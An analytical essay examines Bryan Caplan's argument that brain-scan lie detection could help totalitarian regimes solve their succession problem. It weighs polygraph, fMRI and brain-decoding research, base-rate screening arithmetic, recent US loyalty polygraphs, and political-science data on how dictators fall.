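# Brain-scanning lie detection and the permanence of totalitarian rule

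## What did Bryan Caplan argue about brain scanning and tyranny?

Stable totalitarianism is a hypothetical condition in which a totalitarian regime stays in power for many centuries or forever. No regime has done so. Hitler's Germany lasted twelve years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died in 1953, and it broke up in 1991. China began to relax soon after Mao Zedong's death in 1976. The American economist Bryan Caplan argued that the world was mostly lucky, and that such regimes are not necessarily short-lived by nature. He previewed the argument on the blog Econlib in 2005 and published it as "The Totalitarian Threat", the last chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

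Brain scanning is a small part of Caplan's argument. He suggested that a regime might one day scan its own officials to find those who had stopped believing in the system and keep them out of top positions. Later writers on AI broadened this into a worry about lie detection, meaning any method of inferring from body, brain, speech or behaviour whether people believe what they say. Caplan wrote only of brain scans that reveal thoughts, which he included in a list of possible technologies.

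### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

Caplan argues that totalitarian governments stand apart because they want to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. These governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and Caplan holds that the rulers needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power and used the rest to remake people. People do not want to change in that way, so the rulers must threaten them, and the main way to make a threat credible is to carry it out on a massive scale. Some people cannot change however frightened they are, such as an aristocrat who is required to have proletarian origins or a Jew who is required to be an Aryan. For them the regime builds special prisons or resorts to mass murder.

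Caplan takes his list of totalitarianism's features from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that covers all of life, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Each follows from the aim of remaking human nature. Command of the economy, for example, denies resources to rival centres of power and makes citizens depend on the state for their living. Caplan admits that this description glosses over much hypocrisy. Many people join the party for the economic benefits, and its leaders gradually turn from remaking human nature to keeping control. A totalitarian party therefore always contains members who profess more than they believe.

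An authoritarian government is also undemocratic, but it demands obedience without trying to remake anyone. Caplan thinks authoritarianism has been quite durable and arguably remains the most common form of government, so only the short lifespans of totalitarian regimes are puzzling. He also worries less about authoritarianism than about totalitarianism. In an interview, *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he pointed out that people have lived under authoritarian regimes for most of history and that their lives mostly had meaning. He also classed present-day China as authoritarian. By this classification, totalitarianism can end in a country while the same party continues to govern it.

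### How the twentieth-century regimes ended

Caplan opens his discussion with a passage from a political treatise in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). The passage lists four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, it governs so inefficiently that the masses revolt, it allows a strong and discontented middle group to form, or it loses its self-confidence and willingness to govern. Orwell thought that the rulers' own mental attitude ultimately decides whether they fall. Caplan then looks at what happened in the three main cases.

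Nazi Germany fell to conquest. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so neither the public nor the military pushed him into the war that destroyed him. Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their regimes changed after they died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but released most of the slave labourers, readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the party and let the dissident writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn publish some of his work. Other leading Communists later removed Khrushchev and silenced public talk of the party's past "mistakes", but did not bring back mass murder. As that generation aged, the party found it harder to produce a reliable veteran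 of the Stalin years, and in 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms snowballed. In China, a short power struggle after Mao's death brought Deng Xiaoping to power. Deng in effect privatised farming, moved towards markets and reduced the role of ideology in daily life, and China passed from totalitarian to authoritarian rule.

Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders chose not to continue it, not because the systems stopped working. Both systems were most secure when they performed worst. Communist rule was in no danger while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders could have continued totalitarian policies despite the loss of lives and wealth. Caplan calls the underlying difficulty the problem of succession. A totalitarian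 regime has to ensure that each new generation of leaders stays as committed as the last.

He thinks the regimes could have tried much harder to solve it. The Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet party, could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed along with everyone else he suspected of capitalist leanings. Caplan concedes that these claims about what would have happened rest on few cases. He counts the collapses across the Soviet bloc as basically one observation because they were so closely connected. He also blames the Politburo of 1985 for failing to make holding power its top priority. If he is right, a brain scanner would have been of little use to the Politburo, because it did not care enough about excluding reformers to need a better way of finding them.

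### The totalitarian dilemma

Caplan argued that high officials lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. News of this leaked in despite the censors, and party elites were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves. Caplan told Wiblin and Harris that the morale of this inner circle is in practice the real problem for such regimes, and that the Soviet Union could have carried on if the people at the top had not lost faith in it.

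A regime can protect its future leaders from temptation by isolating the country, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, and this might work for a few generations. But totalitarian societies are poor at innovation, and one that cannot borrow ideas from abroad grows very slowly. Its neighbours grow faster, until they can overthrow it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers must therefore choose between contact with freer countries, which corrupts potential successors, and isolation, which makes the country fall behind. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. Authoritarian rulers hardly face it, because many of them provide tolerable prosperity and foreign travel demoralises their officials only mildly.

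The dilemma exists only because there are free countries. Under a single totalitarian world government, the elite would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and the economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help, since it is easier to avoid all change than to avoid only the dangerous changes. A world of a few totalitarian states, like the three superpowers in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable, because each would need to keep pace only with other stagnant societies. The danger there is secession, because the more countries there are, the more likely it is that one liberalises and makes the others look bad.

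Bostrom objected in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that there is at least a modest chance it would decay, and by then no free country would remain as a safety valve. He held to this view in a later interview on the Utilitarian Podcast, where he called lasting tyranny very unlikely while the world has many centres of power, and put the risk under a world government at medium or higher. He also said that nuclear weapons might make the North Korean dictatorship close to immortal. That weakens one half of his original dilemma, because neighbours cannot easily overthrow a backward state that has nuclear weapons.

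### Closet sceptics and the brain scan

Caplan thinks that better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out but would be unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer. He uses the example of Orwell's telescreen, a two-way television that lets the police watch the viewer. Totalitarian regimes were extremely stable without any such device for as long as their leaders remained committed to totalitarianism, and the decades after Stalin showed that a government can keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The remaining threat to these regimes comes from "closet sceptics", party members who privately doubt the system while professing loyalty to it. They say and do what the party expects, so a camera would reveal little about their doubts.

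In their introduction to the book, Bostrom and Ćirković summarise Caplan's argument about brain scans and add that other new surveillance technologies could make a population easier to control. Caplan would agree, but he does not think totalitarian regimes failed because they couldn't control their populations. Ten years later, though, when Robert Wiblin suggested that cheap mass surveillance might stabilise the Chinese government for a long time, Caplan accepted the point, provided that the government backed the surveillance with threats.

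To catch a closet sceptic, a regime would need to know what that person is thinking. In Orwell's novel, one of the few scientific questions still under study is how to discover people's thoughts against their will. Caplan writes that advances in brain research could make this possible. In his one sentence on brain scans, he writes that they "might one day be used to screen closet sceptics out of the party". He does not describe a machine or discuss how often one would err.

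In Caplan's argument, if the party screened every candidate for high office and rejected the doubters, the next leader would be a believer, and so would the colleagues who chose the leader after that. Screening would also ease the totalitarian dilemma, though Caplan does not spell this out. A regime could send officials abroad to learn and trade, and test them when they came home.

Brain scans for doubt may miss one of the dangers Orwell described. Caplan quotes him as identifying the key danger to the system as "the growth of liberalism and scepticism" in the rulers' own ranks. In the full passage, Orwell names two genuine dangers, and the other is that a new group of able, under-employed and power-hungry people splits off. Such people may fully believe the ideology, in which case a scan for doubt would not detect them.

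Caplan lists several other ways to solve the succession problem, and he is bolder about some of them. New psychiatric drugs might make people docile without noticeably reducing their productivity. Political orientation has a significant genetic component, so a regime could use genetic tests to bar citizens disposed to critical thinking from the party. A more ambitious regime could take over reproduction, by selective abortion or by breeding loyal citizens in test tubes and raising them in state orphanages. Caplan thinks this would soon make a closet sceptic's chance of reaching the top extremely small.

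Extending the leader's life would work differently, because a ruler who never dies needs no successor. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Caplan gave an 80% probability that Stalin would still be ruling the Soviet Union if his life-extension programme had worked. Wiblin objected that the researcher Anders Sandberg had estimated only a moderate gain, because leaders often lose power for reasons other than death. Caplan replied that this is not true of fully totalitarian regimes. Among those he had mentioned, he could think of only one ruler who fell while alive, Pol Pot of Cambodia, who was removed by a Vietnamese invasion. That answer omitted Hitler, whose rule also ended in military defeat.

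Some critics of Orwell have argued that technology works against tyranny, as when fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. Caplan accepts that this happened and says the effect of future technology is hard to predict. For example, genetic screening might prevent the birth of a future Stalin instead of a future dissident. He still expects technology to eventually provide what totalitarianism needs to be stable.

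### The probabilities

Caplan writes that economists like to make people put numbers on risks, because explicit numbers clarify a debate even when nobody has definitive ones. He gave five estimates of the probability that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
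| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they choose | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's estimate changes far more with the political condition than with the technological one. The probability rises a little over threefold between the two genetic scenarios and 250-fold between the two scenarios for the number of countries. Even the genetic scenarios reveal little about the effect of technology itself, since the screening is equally good in both and only the control over it differs. Part of the political effect comes from how Caplan defined the event. A world totalitarian government can hardly exist while the world has as many countries as it has now, so the 0.1% is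 low almost by definition. These figures exclude a single country that used brain scans to stay totalitarian for ever.

These estimates are also hard to reconcile with the text around them. If one world state carries a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance that the world's countries merge into one can be at most 20%. Yet Caplan writes that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". He may have meant a union loose enough to keep countries separate, but if not, 5% is too low given his own premises.

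Caplan gave no figure for brain scanning, drugs or life extension, and his figures for genetic screening cannot be applied to brain scanning. The 3% figure depends on private use, in which parents with varied tastes produce varied children, and Caplan describes no private use of brain scans with a similar effect. In a 2008 Econlib post, he repeated the 5% figure and called the subject worth thinking about on the scale of world history, but told readers who had come to fear for their own future that they were taking him too seriously.

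### Caplan's remedy

Caplan's remedy is mostly political. He wants to preserve competition between governments, and he argues that countries can get most of the benefits of economic integration through free trade, without merging. He would also like historians to make the link between centralised power and totalitarianism as familiar as the link between racial hatred and genocide. He is wary of grand plans to save humanity from other catastrophes, because people could use fear of a looming disaster to argue for a world government.

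Caplan's rule for technology is freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny of government. He does not propose a ban, because it is extremely difficult in a decentralised world to stop a technology that people want to buy, and because research on the brain, genetics and ageing has enormous direct benefits. He applies the rule to genetic engineering, where critics warn of a slippery slope, and agrees that there is one for parents and another for the state. He argues that parents with complete control over their children's genes would produce a healthier and cleverer version of today's varied population, while a government with the same control could produce a population conformist enough to make totalitarianism stable. In a later essay, *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he compares this to contraception, which is harmless when individuals control their own and dystopian when the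 government controls it for them.

Caplan does not work out how the rule would apply to brain scanning. It would leave research and medicine free and put the burden on any government that wanted to scan its officials or citizens. The rule depends on courts, legislators or voters strong enough to do the scrutinising, so it has to be in place before a totalitarian party takes power.

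## Could a machine tell who is disloyal?

Caplan wrote that brain scans might one day screen closet sceptics out of the party, but he did not say what the scans would test for. A regime might want to know whether an official is lying about something he did (such as meeting a foreign diplomat), whether he privately doubts the ideology, or how he would behave as leader. Most laboratory research on lie detection concerns lies about past facts, but Caplan's argument requires a test of private belief and, ideally, a forecast of conduct in power.

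*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) explains why lie detection depends so much on the kind of question asked. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a definite answer. Whether someone ever revealed classified information is harder to answer, because people may be unsure what counts and may even believe they are lying when their answer is true. Vetting applicants is harder still, since the examiner has to infer future behaviour from past behaviour that may be quite different. Questions about belief are vaguer than any of these, because an official may accept the ideology, despise the leader and be undecided about the latest five-year plan.

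Forecasting is also difficult. Gorbachev's reforms began moderately and then snowballed, so even a perfect reading of his intentions in 1985 might not have predicted what followed. The Cambridge researchers Julia Gottwald and Barbara Sahakian similarly wrote in PsyPost's *Brain scanners allow scientists to 'read minds'* (2017) that a scan might detect an implicit racial bias but would not predict how the person behaves in the real world.

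### The polygraph

A polygraph records bodily reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The machine cannot distinguish a liar's fear of exposure from an honest person's fear of a false accusation, because either can raise the heart rate.

The National Research Council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies. All concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four simulated screening by adding general questions afterwards. Among people with no training in beating the test, polygraphs distinguished lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". The council thought accuracy was almost certainly lower outside the laboratory, and that screening was less accurate than investigating a known incident. Overall, it called the evidence "scanty and scientifically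 weak".

Some of the council's findings would matter even more in a dictatorship. There is evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think them guilty. In a totalitarian state, the stigmatised could include anyone whose parents the regime distrusts. People can also deliberately alter every reaction that a polygraph records, by physical or mental means. The council worried most about serious spies, who have the motive and the resources to learn how, but ambitious people who secretly doubt the regime would have the motive too.

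### Lie detection by brain scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood flow. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes two ways to use it on a suspect. An examiner can show the suspect a picture of the crime scene and look for signs of recognition. The examiner can also look for signs of conflict, on the theory that the truth comes naturally and a liar has to suppress it.

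Researchers usually train a computer model on a person's brain activity during answers already known to be true or false, then use it to classify that person's new answers. Gottwald and Sahakian put the typical accuracy at about 90%, against about 70% for the polygraph. The psychologist Giorgio Ganis told Inverse, in *2 Simple Mental Tricks Helped Liars Beat a Brain-Scanning Lie Detector Test*, that fMRI accuracy reached the high 80s in the laboratory but was not reliably better than that of measures such as sweating.

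Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues had already tested countermeasures in *Lying in the Scanner* (2010). They used a concealed information test, which looks for an unusual response to the one item in a series that a person is hiding. The scans identified every deceptive participant when nobody tried to beat the test, but accuracy fell to 33% when participants used covert countermeasures. In the later experiment that Inverse covered, two mental tricks reduced accuracy by 20 percent, a much smaller loss but still a serious one for a test of high officials.

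Other tricks need little equipment or training. According to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, people can do mental arithmetic during the control questions, which weakens the contrast between truth and lies. *Deception research today* reports a response-time experiment in which researchers briefly trained participants and told them to lie faster. Their lies then became indistinguishable from their truthful answers. In another experiment, people who lied more often showed a smaller delay when lying, perhaps because lying had become easier.

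That last finding is a particular problem for Caplan's scenario. A closet sceptic who has praised the party every day for twenty years may no longer need to suppress anything when he does it again. A test for recognition would not help much, because an examiner cannot show doubt on a screen. A regime could test whether an official recognises the pages of a banned book, but the censors would recognise them too. Fear may help the examiner, though. *Deception research today* also describes an fMRI study in which brain activity differed more between lies and truthful answers when participants believed a lie detector was on.

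Judges have ruled that fMRI lie detection is not ready for court, but some of the obstacles to using it there would not trouble a dictator. Gottwald and Sahakian worry that even a test with 90% accuracy could send an innocent person to prison, and that a scan can at best show what a person believes, which may be a false memory. But a regime looking for sceptics wants to know what people believe. An unwilling person can also ruin a scan by moving slightly, but this would matter little to a regime, which could treat fidgeting as a refusal and therefore as a sign of guilt.

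### Decoding words from the brain

Brain decoding uses a trained model to try to reconstruct the words, images or intentions in a person's brain activity, rather than to detect lies. In 2023 a team led by Alexander Huth at the University of Texas at Austin recorded fMRI signals from three people as each listened to 16 hours of stories. The team built a separate decoder for each person and tested it on new stories. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that the decoders usually got the gist and sometimes the exact words. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoders could also identify which of five short stories a person was silently imagining.

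Huth's team also tested whether anyone could use a decoder on an unwilling person. A decoder trained on one participant failed on another, so each person needed their own, which took hours of cooperation to train. Participants could also defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. A totalitarian state could make officials sit through the training, but it would find it harder to stop them from using these tactics.

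Researchers have since moved towards magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which a helmet-like scanner picks up the magnetic fields that active brain cells produce. Brain2Qwerty, a system from Meta, uses MEG to work out what people are typing. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, in which volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the letters appear. Among the 19 people whose MEG recordings the team analysed, the system got 29% of characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participant. A second version, trained on nine people who each typed for about ten hours in the scanner, got 61% of words right on average and 78% for the best participant, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery*. Accuracy rose with the amount of training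 data, so it may well rise further.

These results are weak evidence that a machine could read secret thoughts, because the participants were typing the sentences that the system decoded. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which sets out a contest in decoding speech from MEG, treats typing as a separate problem because it is unclear how patients who cannot move their fingers could use a typing decoder. Surgical implants are more accurate, but the best-known ones also decode attempted movement. One let a man with paralysed hands write at 90 characters a minute with 94% accuracy by imagining that he was holding a pen. If a closet sceptic typed or tried to write that he loved the party, even a perfect decoder of this kind would output those words.

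Decoding speech without surgery is less advanced. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used data from 723 people who read or listened to five million words, and outperformed earlier methods. Its model processed all the words of a sentence together. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) found that much of the benefit of doing so came from word timing rather than brain activity. Each word had a three-second window of recording, and the model could use the overlap between windows to infer how long each word lasted, which helped it guess the word. When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recordings with an artificial signal that had the same overlaps, the model scored 22.0%, compared with 22.3% on real recordings.

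They removed the shortcut by decoding each word on its own, which produced better sentences. With five recordings of each word and help from a language model, their method got 36.6% of words wrong. But it chose from only 92 words and was given the start time of each one. The participant was also listening to the speech. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that listening is easier to study than inner speech because researchers know what the person heard and when. With inner speech, they have to tell the experiment's cues apart from the words they are trying to decode.

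One of the protections that Huth's team found, the need for hours of cooperation from each person, may be weakening. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) reports better-than-chance decoding of imagined words in people whose data the decoder was not trained on. Better-than-chance decoding can still be very inaccurate, but if the method improves, a regime might not need each official to cooperate for so long. Current systems are far from being able to follow unguarded inner speech for a whole day. A decoder that could do so would be much more dangerous to a closet sceptic than a lie detector, because he could not prepare for it as he could for a set of questions.

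### Faces, voices and writing

An AI system that judged officials by their faces, voices or writing would be far more convenient than a scanner, because a regime could apply it to every speech and meeting without requiring anyone to lie still. In 2003 the National Research Council considered facial expressions, voice quality and demeanour, and found that none of the alternatives to the polygraph had outperformed it. AI can now analyse speech, video and text far better than any system available then, but finding good training examples is still a problem.

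A model learns to recognise liars from correctly labelled examples, which experimenters can get by asking volunteers to lie. To train a model to detect disloyalty, a regime would need recordings of officials whose private beliefs it already knew. It could use defectors, but people who acted on their doubts may differ from those who stayed and kept quiet. It could use officials who confessed, but under a reign of terror many loyal people confess too. A model trained on those labels might learn to recognise the kind of people the police chose to arrest, whether or not they were disloyal.

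### Screening 10,000 officials

Suppose a regime nevertheless has a test that catches 80% of sceptics and wrongly flags 16% of loyal officials. The National Research Council used these figures in an example about spies, and considered them too generous to the polygraph. The test's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people tested who really are disloyal.

| Sceptics among 10,000 officials | Sceptics flagged | Loyal officials flagged | Share of those flagged who are sceptics | Share of those who pass who are sceptics |
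|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 56% | 5.6% |

With ten sceptics, the test flags about 200 loyal officials for every sceptic it finds. The regime could demand stronger signs of deception before flagging anyone. In the National Research Council's example, this reduces false positives to 39, but eight of the ten spies pass. The council found that the base rate affects this trade-off much more than the test's threshold or accuracy does. It concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to screen staff at the US Department of Energy's laboratories, where spies are presumably very rare.

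Closet sceptics may be much more common than spies. Caplan notes that many people join a totalitarian party for the economic benefits, so one in five is plausible, though nobody knows the real figure. At that rate, more than half of the people flagged would be sceptics. A court could not convict anyone on those odds. But a ruler who cares only about keeping sceptics out can reject everyone the test flags, and totalitarian rulers have killed people on much weaker grounds, such as having aristocratic parents. Rejecting loyal officials also causes political problems, but the test still works as a filter. If the regime drew its next leader at random from those who passed, the chance of getting a sceptic would fall from 20% to 5.6%.

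### Testing the same people again

A regime could reduce that chance further by testing officials repeatedly and promoting only those who passed every time. If errors were independent from one round to the next, about 0.03% of sceptics and 42% of loyal officials would pass five rounds. Probably none of the 2,000 sceptics would be left, but about 3,350 of the 8,000 loyal officials would remain, which is plenty to run a government.

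The errors are unlikely to be independent, because many of their causes stay with a person from one test to the next. A sceptic who has learned a countermeasure can use it every time. One who lies easily will probably still lie easily next year, and each test he passes gives him more practice. An anxious but loyal official may fail again and again. Switching between different kinds of test would help only if the same people could not beat them all.

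A small change to the example shows how much this matters. If a tenth of the sceptics can always beat the test, but it still catches 80% of sceptics overall, five rounds leave about 200 sceptics instead of none. They would make up between 3% and 6% of the survivors, depending on whether the same loyal officials failed each time or different ones did.

For a single succession, that may be good enough. But Caplan was concerned with a regime that lasts 1,000 years, which would have about fifty successions if each leader ruled for twenty years. Suppose that a fifth of every generation are sceptics and that the regime picks each leader at random from those who pass. If the test's errors were independent from one round to the next, five rounds of testing would give the regime about a 99% chance of never choosing a sceptic. If a tenth of sceptics could always beat the test, that chance would fall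 to between about 5% and 23%. A regime that wanted to last would therefore have to worry most about the few people its test could never catch, and it could learn little about them from a high average accuracy.

Trust in the test could make disloyal people who pass it more dangerous. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph might lead agencies to relax their other security measures. Officials who trusted the test would take five passes as strong evidence that a sceptic was loyal.

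### Polygraphs in Washington

Officials in the United States have recently faced tests of this kind, though its government is not totalitarian. In April 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the bureau to begin polygraphing employees to find out who had leaked to the media, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). A spokesperson said the leaks had potentially damaged the bureau's security protocols. That July the *New York Times* reported that the questions went beyond leaks. An examiner asked one senior employee whether they had said anything negative about Patel, as Marcus recounts in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*. Dozens of officials had to take the test, though Adnkronos' *N.Y. Times, FBI employees' loyalty tested by lie detector* (2025) notes that it was unclear how many faced questions about Patel.

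Patel told the Senate in May 2026, "I don't order any polygraph tests." According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the *New York Times* reported the opposite, citing several people familiar with recent tests.

The practice has also reached more senior people. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, September 2026) reported on a hunt for people who had leaked to journalists. *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (CBS News) reported that some of the highest-ranking officials in the US military had taken tests. In November the Justice Department threatened its own top officials with polygraphs, according to *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026).

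Even the question about Patel concerned what the employee might have said, not what they privately thought. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, was sceptical of the tests even as a way of finding leakers, calling them "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (O'Neill, 2026).

Even an inaccurate lie detector can frighten people. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably deters some misconduct and prompts some confessions, and that these effects depend more on people's belief in the test than on its accuracy. According to Neavling's summary of the *New York Times* report, in *FBI Under Patel Uses Polygraphs to Root Out Critics*, the FBI's polygraph tests caused fear and departures. This evidence is thin, and it does not show whether the people who left were disloyal or merely unwilling to work under suspicion.

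Fear alone would not remove closet sceptics, who already keep their doubts to themselves. It might create more of them if officials who now criticise the leader openly started hiding their views. But the National Research Council also thought that screening might deter people who are poor security risks from applying for jobs. A closet sceptic who believed that the machine worked might likewise turn down a promotion that required a test. Even a machine that did not work could then help to keep sceptics out of high office, as long as the regime could hide how often it was wrong.

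## Would a reliable detector keep a regime in power?

Suppose a regime had a detector that could find most of the officials who doubted the ideology or were plotting against the leader. How much longer the regime would last depends on what usually brings such governments down. Political scientists have collected data on how dictatorships fall, but most of the dictatorships they studied were authoritarian rather than totalitarian, so the data bear only indirectly on Caplan's argument.

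### How dictators fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik looked at authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He left out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish what happened in 303 cases.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
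| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

These figures support Caplan's view that rulers have more to fear from their own elite than from the public. They are weaker support for scanning people for doubt, because Svolik counted the falls of leaders, not regimes. One of his 205 cases is Khrushchev. Leonid Brezhnev replaced him in 1964, and Communist rule continued for another 27 years. The men who removed Khrushchev would probably have passed a test of faith in communism, so to protect him, a machine would have had to detect their plans.

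Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that, since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of dictators' exits and popular protests for a larger share. A loyalty test for officials is less useful against mass protests, though it may still matter whether soldiers obey orders. In Romania in 1989, protests spread across the country and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest.

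Svolik also explains why insiders rarely bring down a dictator who has already gained full control. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule. Before gaining full control, a dictator shares power with allies, and their threat to replace him is the only effective check on him. A reliable detector would remove that check by exposing their plans, so it might be most useful to a ruler still on his way to absolute power. His allies would have good reason to stop him from getting one.

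### When the ruler dies

Even an unchallenged ruler eventually dies, and Caplan's argument is mainly about what happens next. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), reports that the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When dictators left office in other ways, the figures were 43% and 32%. A ruler who lasts until his death leaves behind an elite that chose not to challenge him, and its members would risk their own privileges by fighting over the succession.

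These data do not show whether succession is a smaller problem than Caplan thought. His question is whether new leaders stay committed to totalitarianism, but Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted a regime as intact if the same group held power under the same rules. By that standard, the successions after Stalin and Mao look smooth, because the Communist party went on ruling in both countries.

The survival rates are also too low for a regime that wants to last 1,000 years. Highly personal dictatorships collapsed after 22% of their leaders' deaths, and dictatorships with strong institutions after 6%. A regime with a 6% risk of collapse at each of fifty successions would have less than a 5% chance of surviving them all. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to be about 0.2% each time. Caplan can therefore accept that most successions go smoothly and still regard succession as the main obstacle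 to permanent rule.

### Able officials and loyal ones

A detector might also help a regime govern better. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, write that dictators almost always end up short of information and surrounded by "loyal yet incompetent subordinates". One explanation is a trade-off between loyalty and competence. Able officials run a country better, but they are better at plotting and at judging when a plot would succeed. A ruler who cannot tell which able officials are loyal may prefer mediocre ones, who are less dangerous.

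A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a test could change that choice. Suppose a betrayal would harm the ruler nine times as much as appointing an able, loyal official instead of a mediocre one would benefit him. He should then appoint an able candidate only if the chance of betrayal is below 10%. If a fifth of the able candidates are disloyal, he appoints none of them. Suppose he then uses the test from the example of 10,000 officials, which catches 80% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 16% of loyal ones. As before, about 5.6% of those who pass are disloyal, so he can now appoint able candidates who pass.

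The test stops being good enough once more than about 32% of the able candidates are disloyal. The 10% limit also applies to each appointment separately. If the ruler filled a committee of 25 with people who had passed, there would be a 76% chance that at least one was disloyal.

A worse problem arises if able officials are more likely to doubt the regime. Those who understand foreign economies are valuable to it, and by Caplan's account they are also the most likely to lose faith. Purging all doubters could remove the people the regime most needs. The regime could limit the damage by screening only for posts with real power and letting doubters work as engineers or economists under supervision.

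### What a rebellion requires

One disloyal member of a committee may not be able to do much alone. The economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that governments fall when people who hold enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop people from telling one another they want to rebel. It can control schools and news media, hide spies among the population, and pack people so densely that someone overhears whatever they say. It can do all this even more thoroughly to the officials who run the system.

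A detector would be well suited to this task. Plotters have to talk, so the examiner can ask whether anyone has discussed removing the leader, which is a more definite question than one about belief. The regime also needs to catch only one plotter. If a plot requires five people and the test catches each of them 80% of the time, all five will pass about once in 3,000 attempts. A test that caught half of plotters would still expose the plot 97% of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they would not be if the plotters had practised the same countermeasure. The test would also flag loyal people, so the police would have to investigate many imaginary plots.

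A detector might prevent coups quite well and still miss the kind of successor who, in Caplan's account, ended totalitarianism. A reformer who is next in line for the leadership does not need to plot a coup. Gorbachev's colleagues gave him the job, and he used its powers to carry out reforms.

### Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Deng

Caplan thinks perhaps nobody could have foreseen Khrushchev's turn against Stalinism. That makes Khrushchev the best case for a brain scanner, provided he already had doubts while Stalin was alive. But belief may not have decided who won the struggle to succeed Stalin. In CCP Watch's *Joseph Torigian on Elite Transitions in the USSR and the PRC*, the historian Joseph Torigian says scholars used to see the struggles after Stalin and Mao as contests between rival policy platforms, a view he disputes. The Diplomat's *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (2022)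 gives his account of how Khrushchev defeated the old guard in 1957. Khrushchev gave evidence of Stalin-era crimes to Marshal Georgii Zhukov, who controlled the armed forces, and Zhukov presented it. If Torigian is right, a scan for doubt could have limited who competed for power, but compromising information and the army would still have decided the winner.

The party had some warning about Gorbachev. According to The Nation's *Mikhail Gorbachev's New Thinking*, he debated Stalinism with his classmates at university and befriended Zdeněk Mlynář, later a leading figure in Czechoslovakia's attempted reforms of 1968. When the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov was dying in 1984, he wrote a speech recommending Gorbachev as his successor. The Politburo's old guard, who opposed reform, cut the paragraph recommending him and chose Konstantin Chernenko, according to a history book excerpted in Far Outliers'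 *How Gorbachev Came to Power* (2014). The Politburo appointed Gorbachev the following year anyway.

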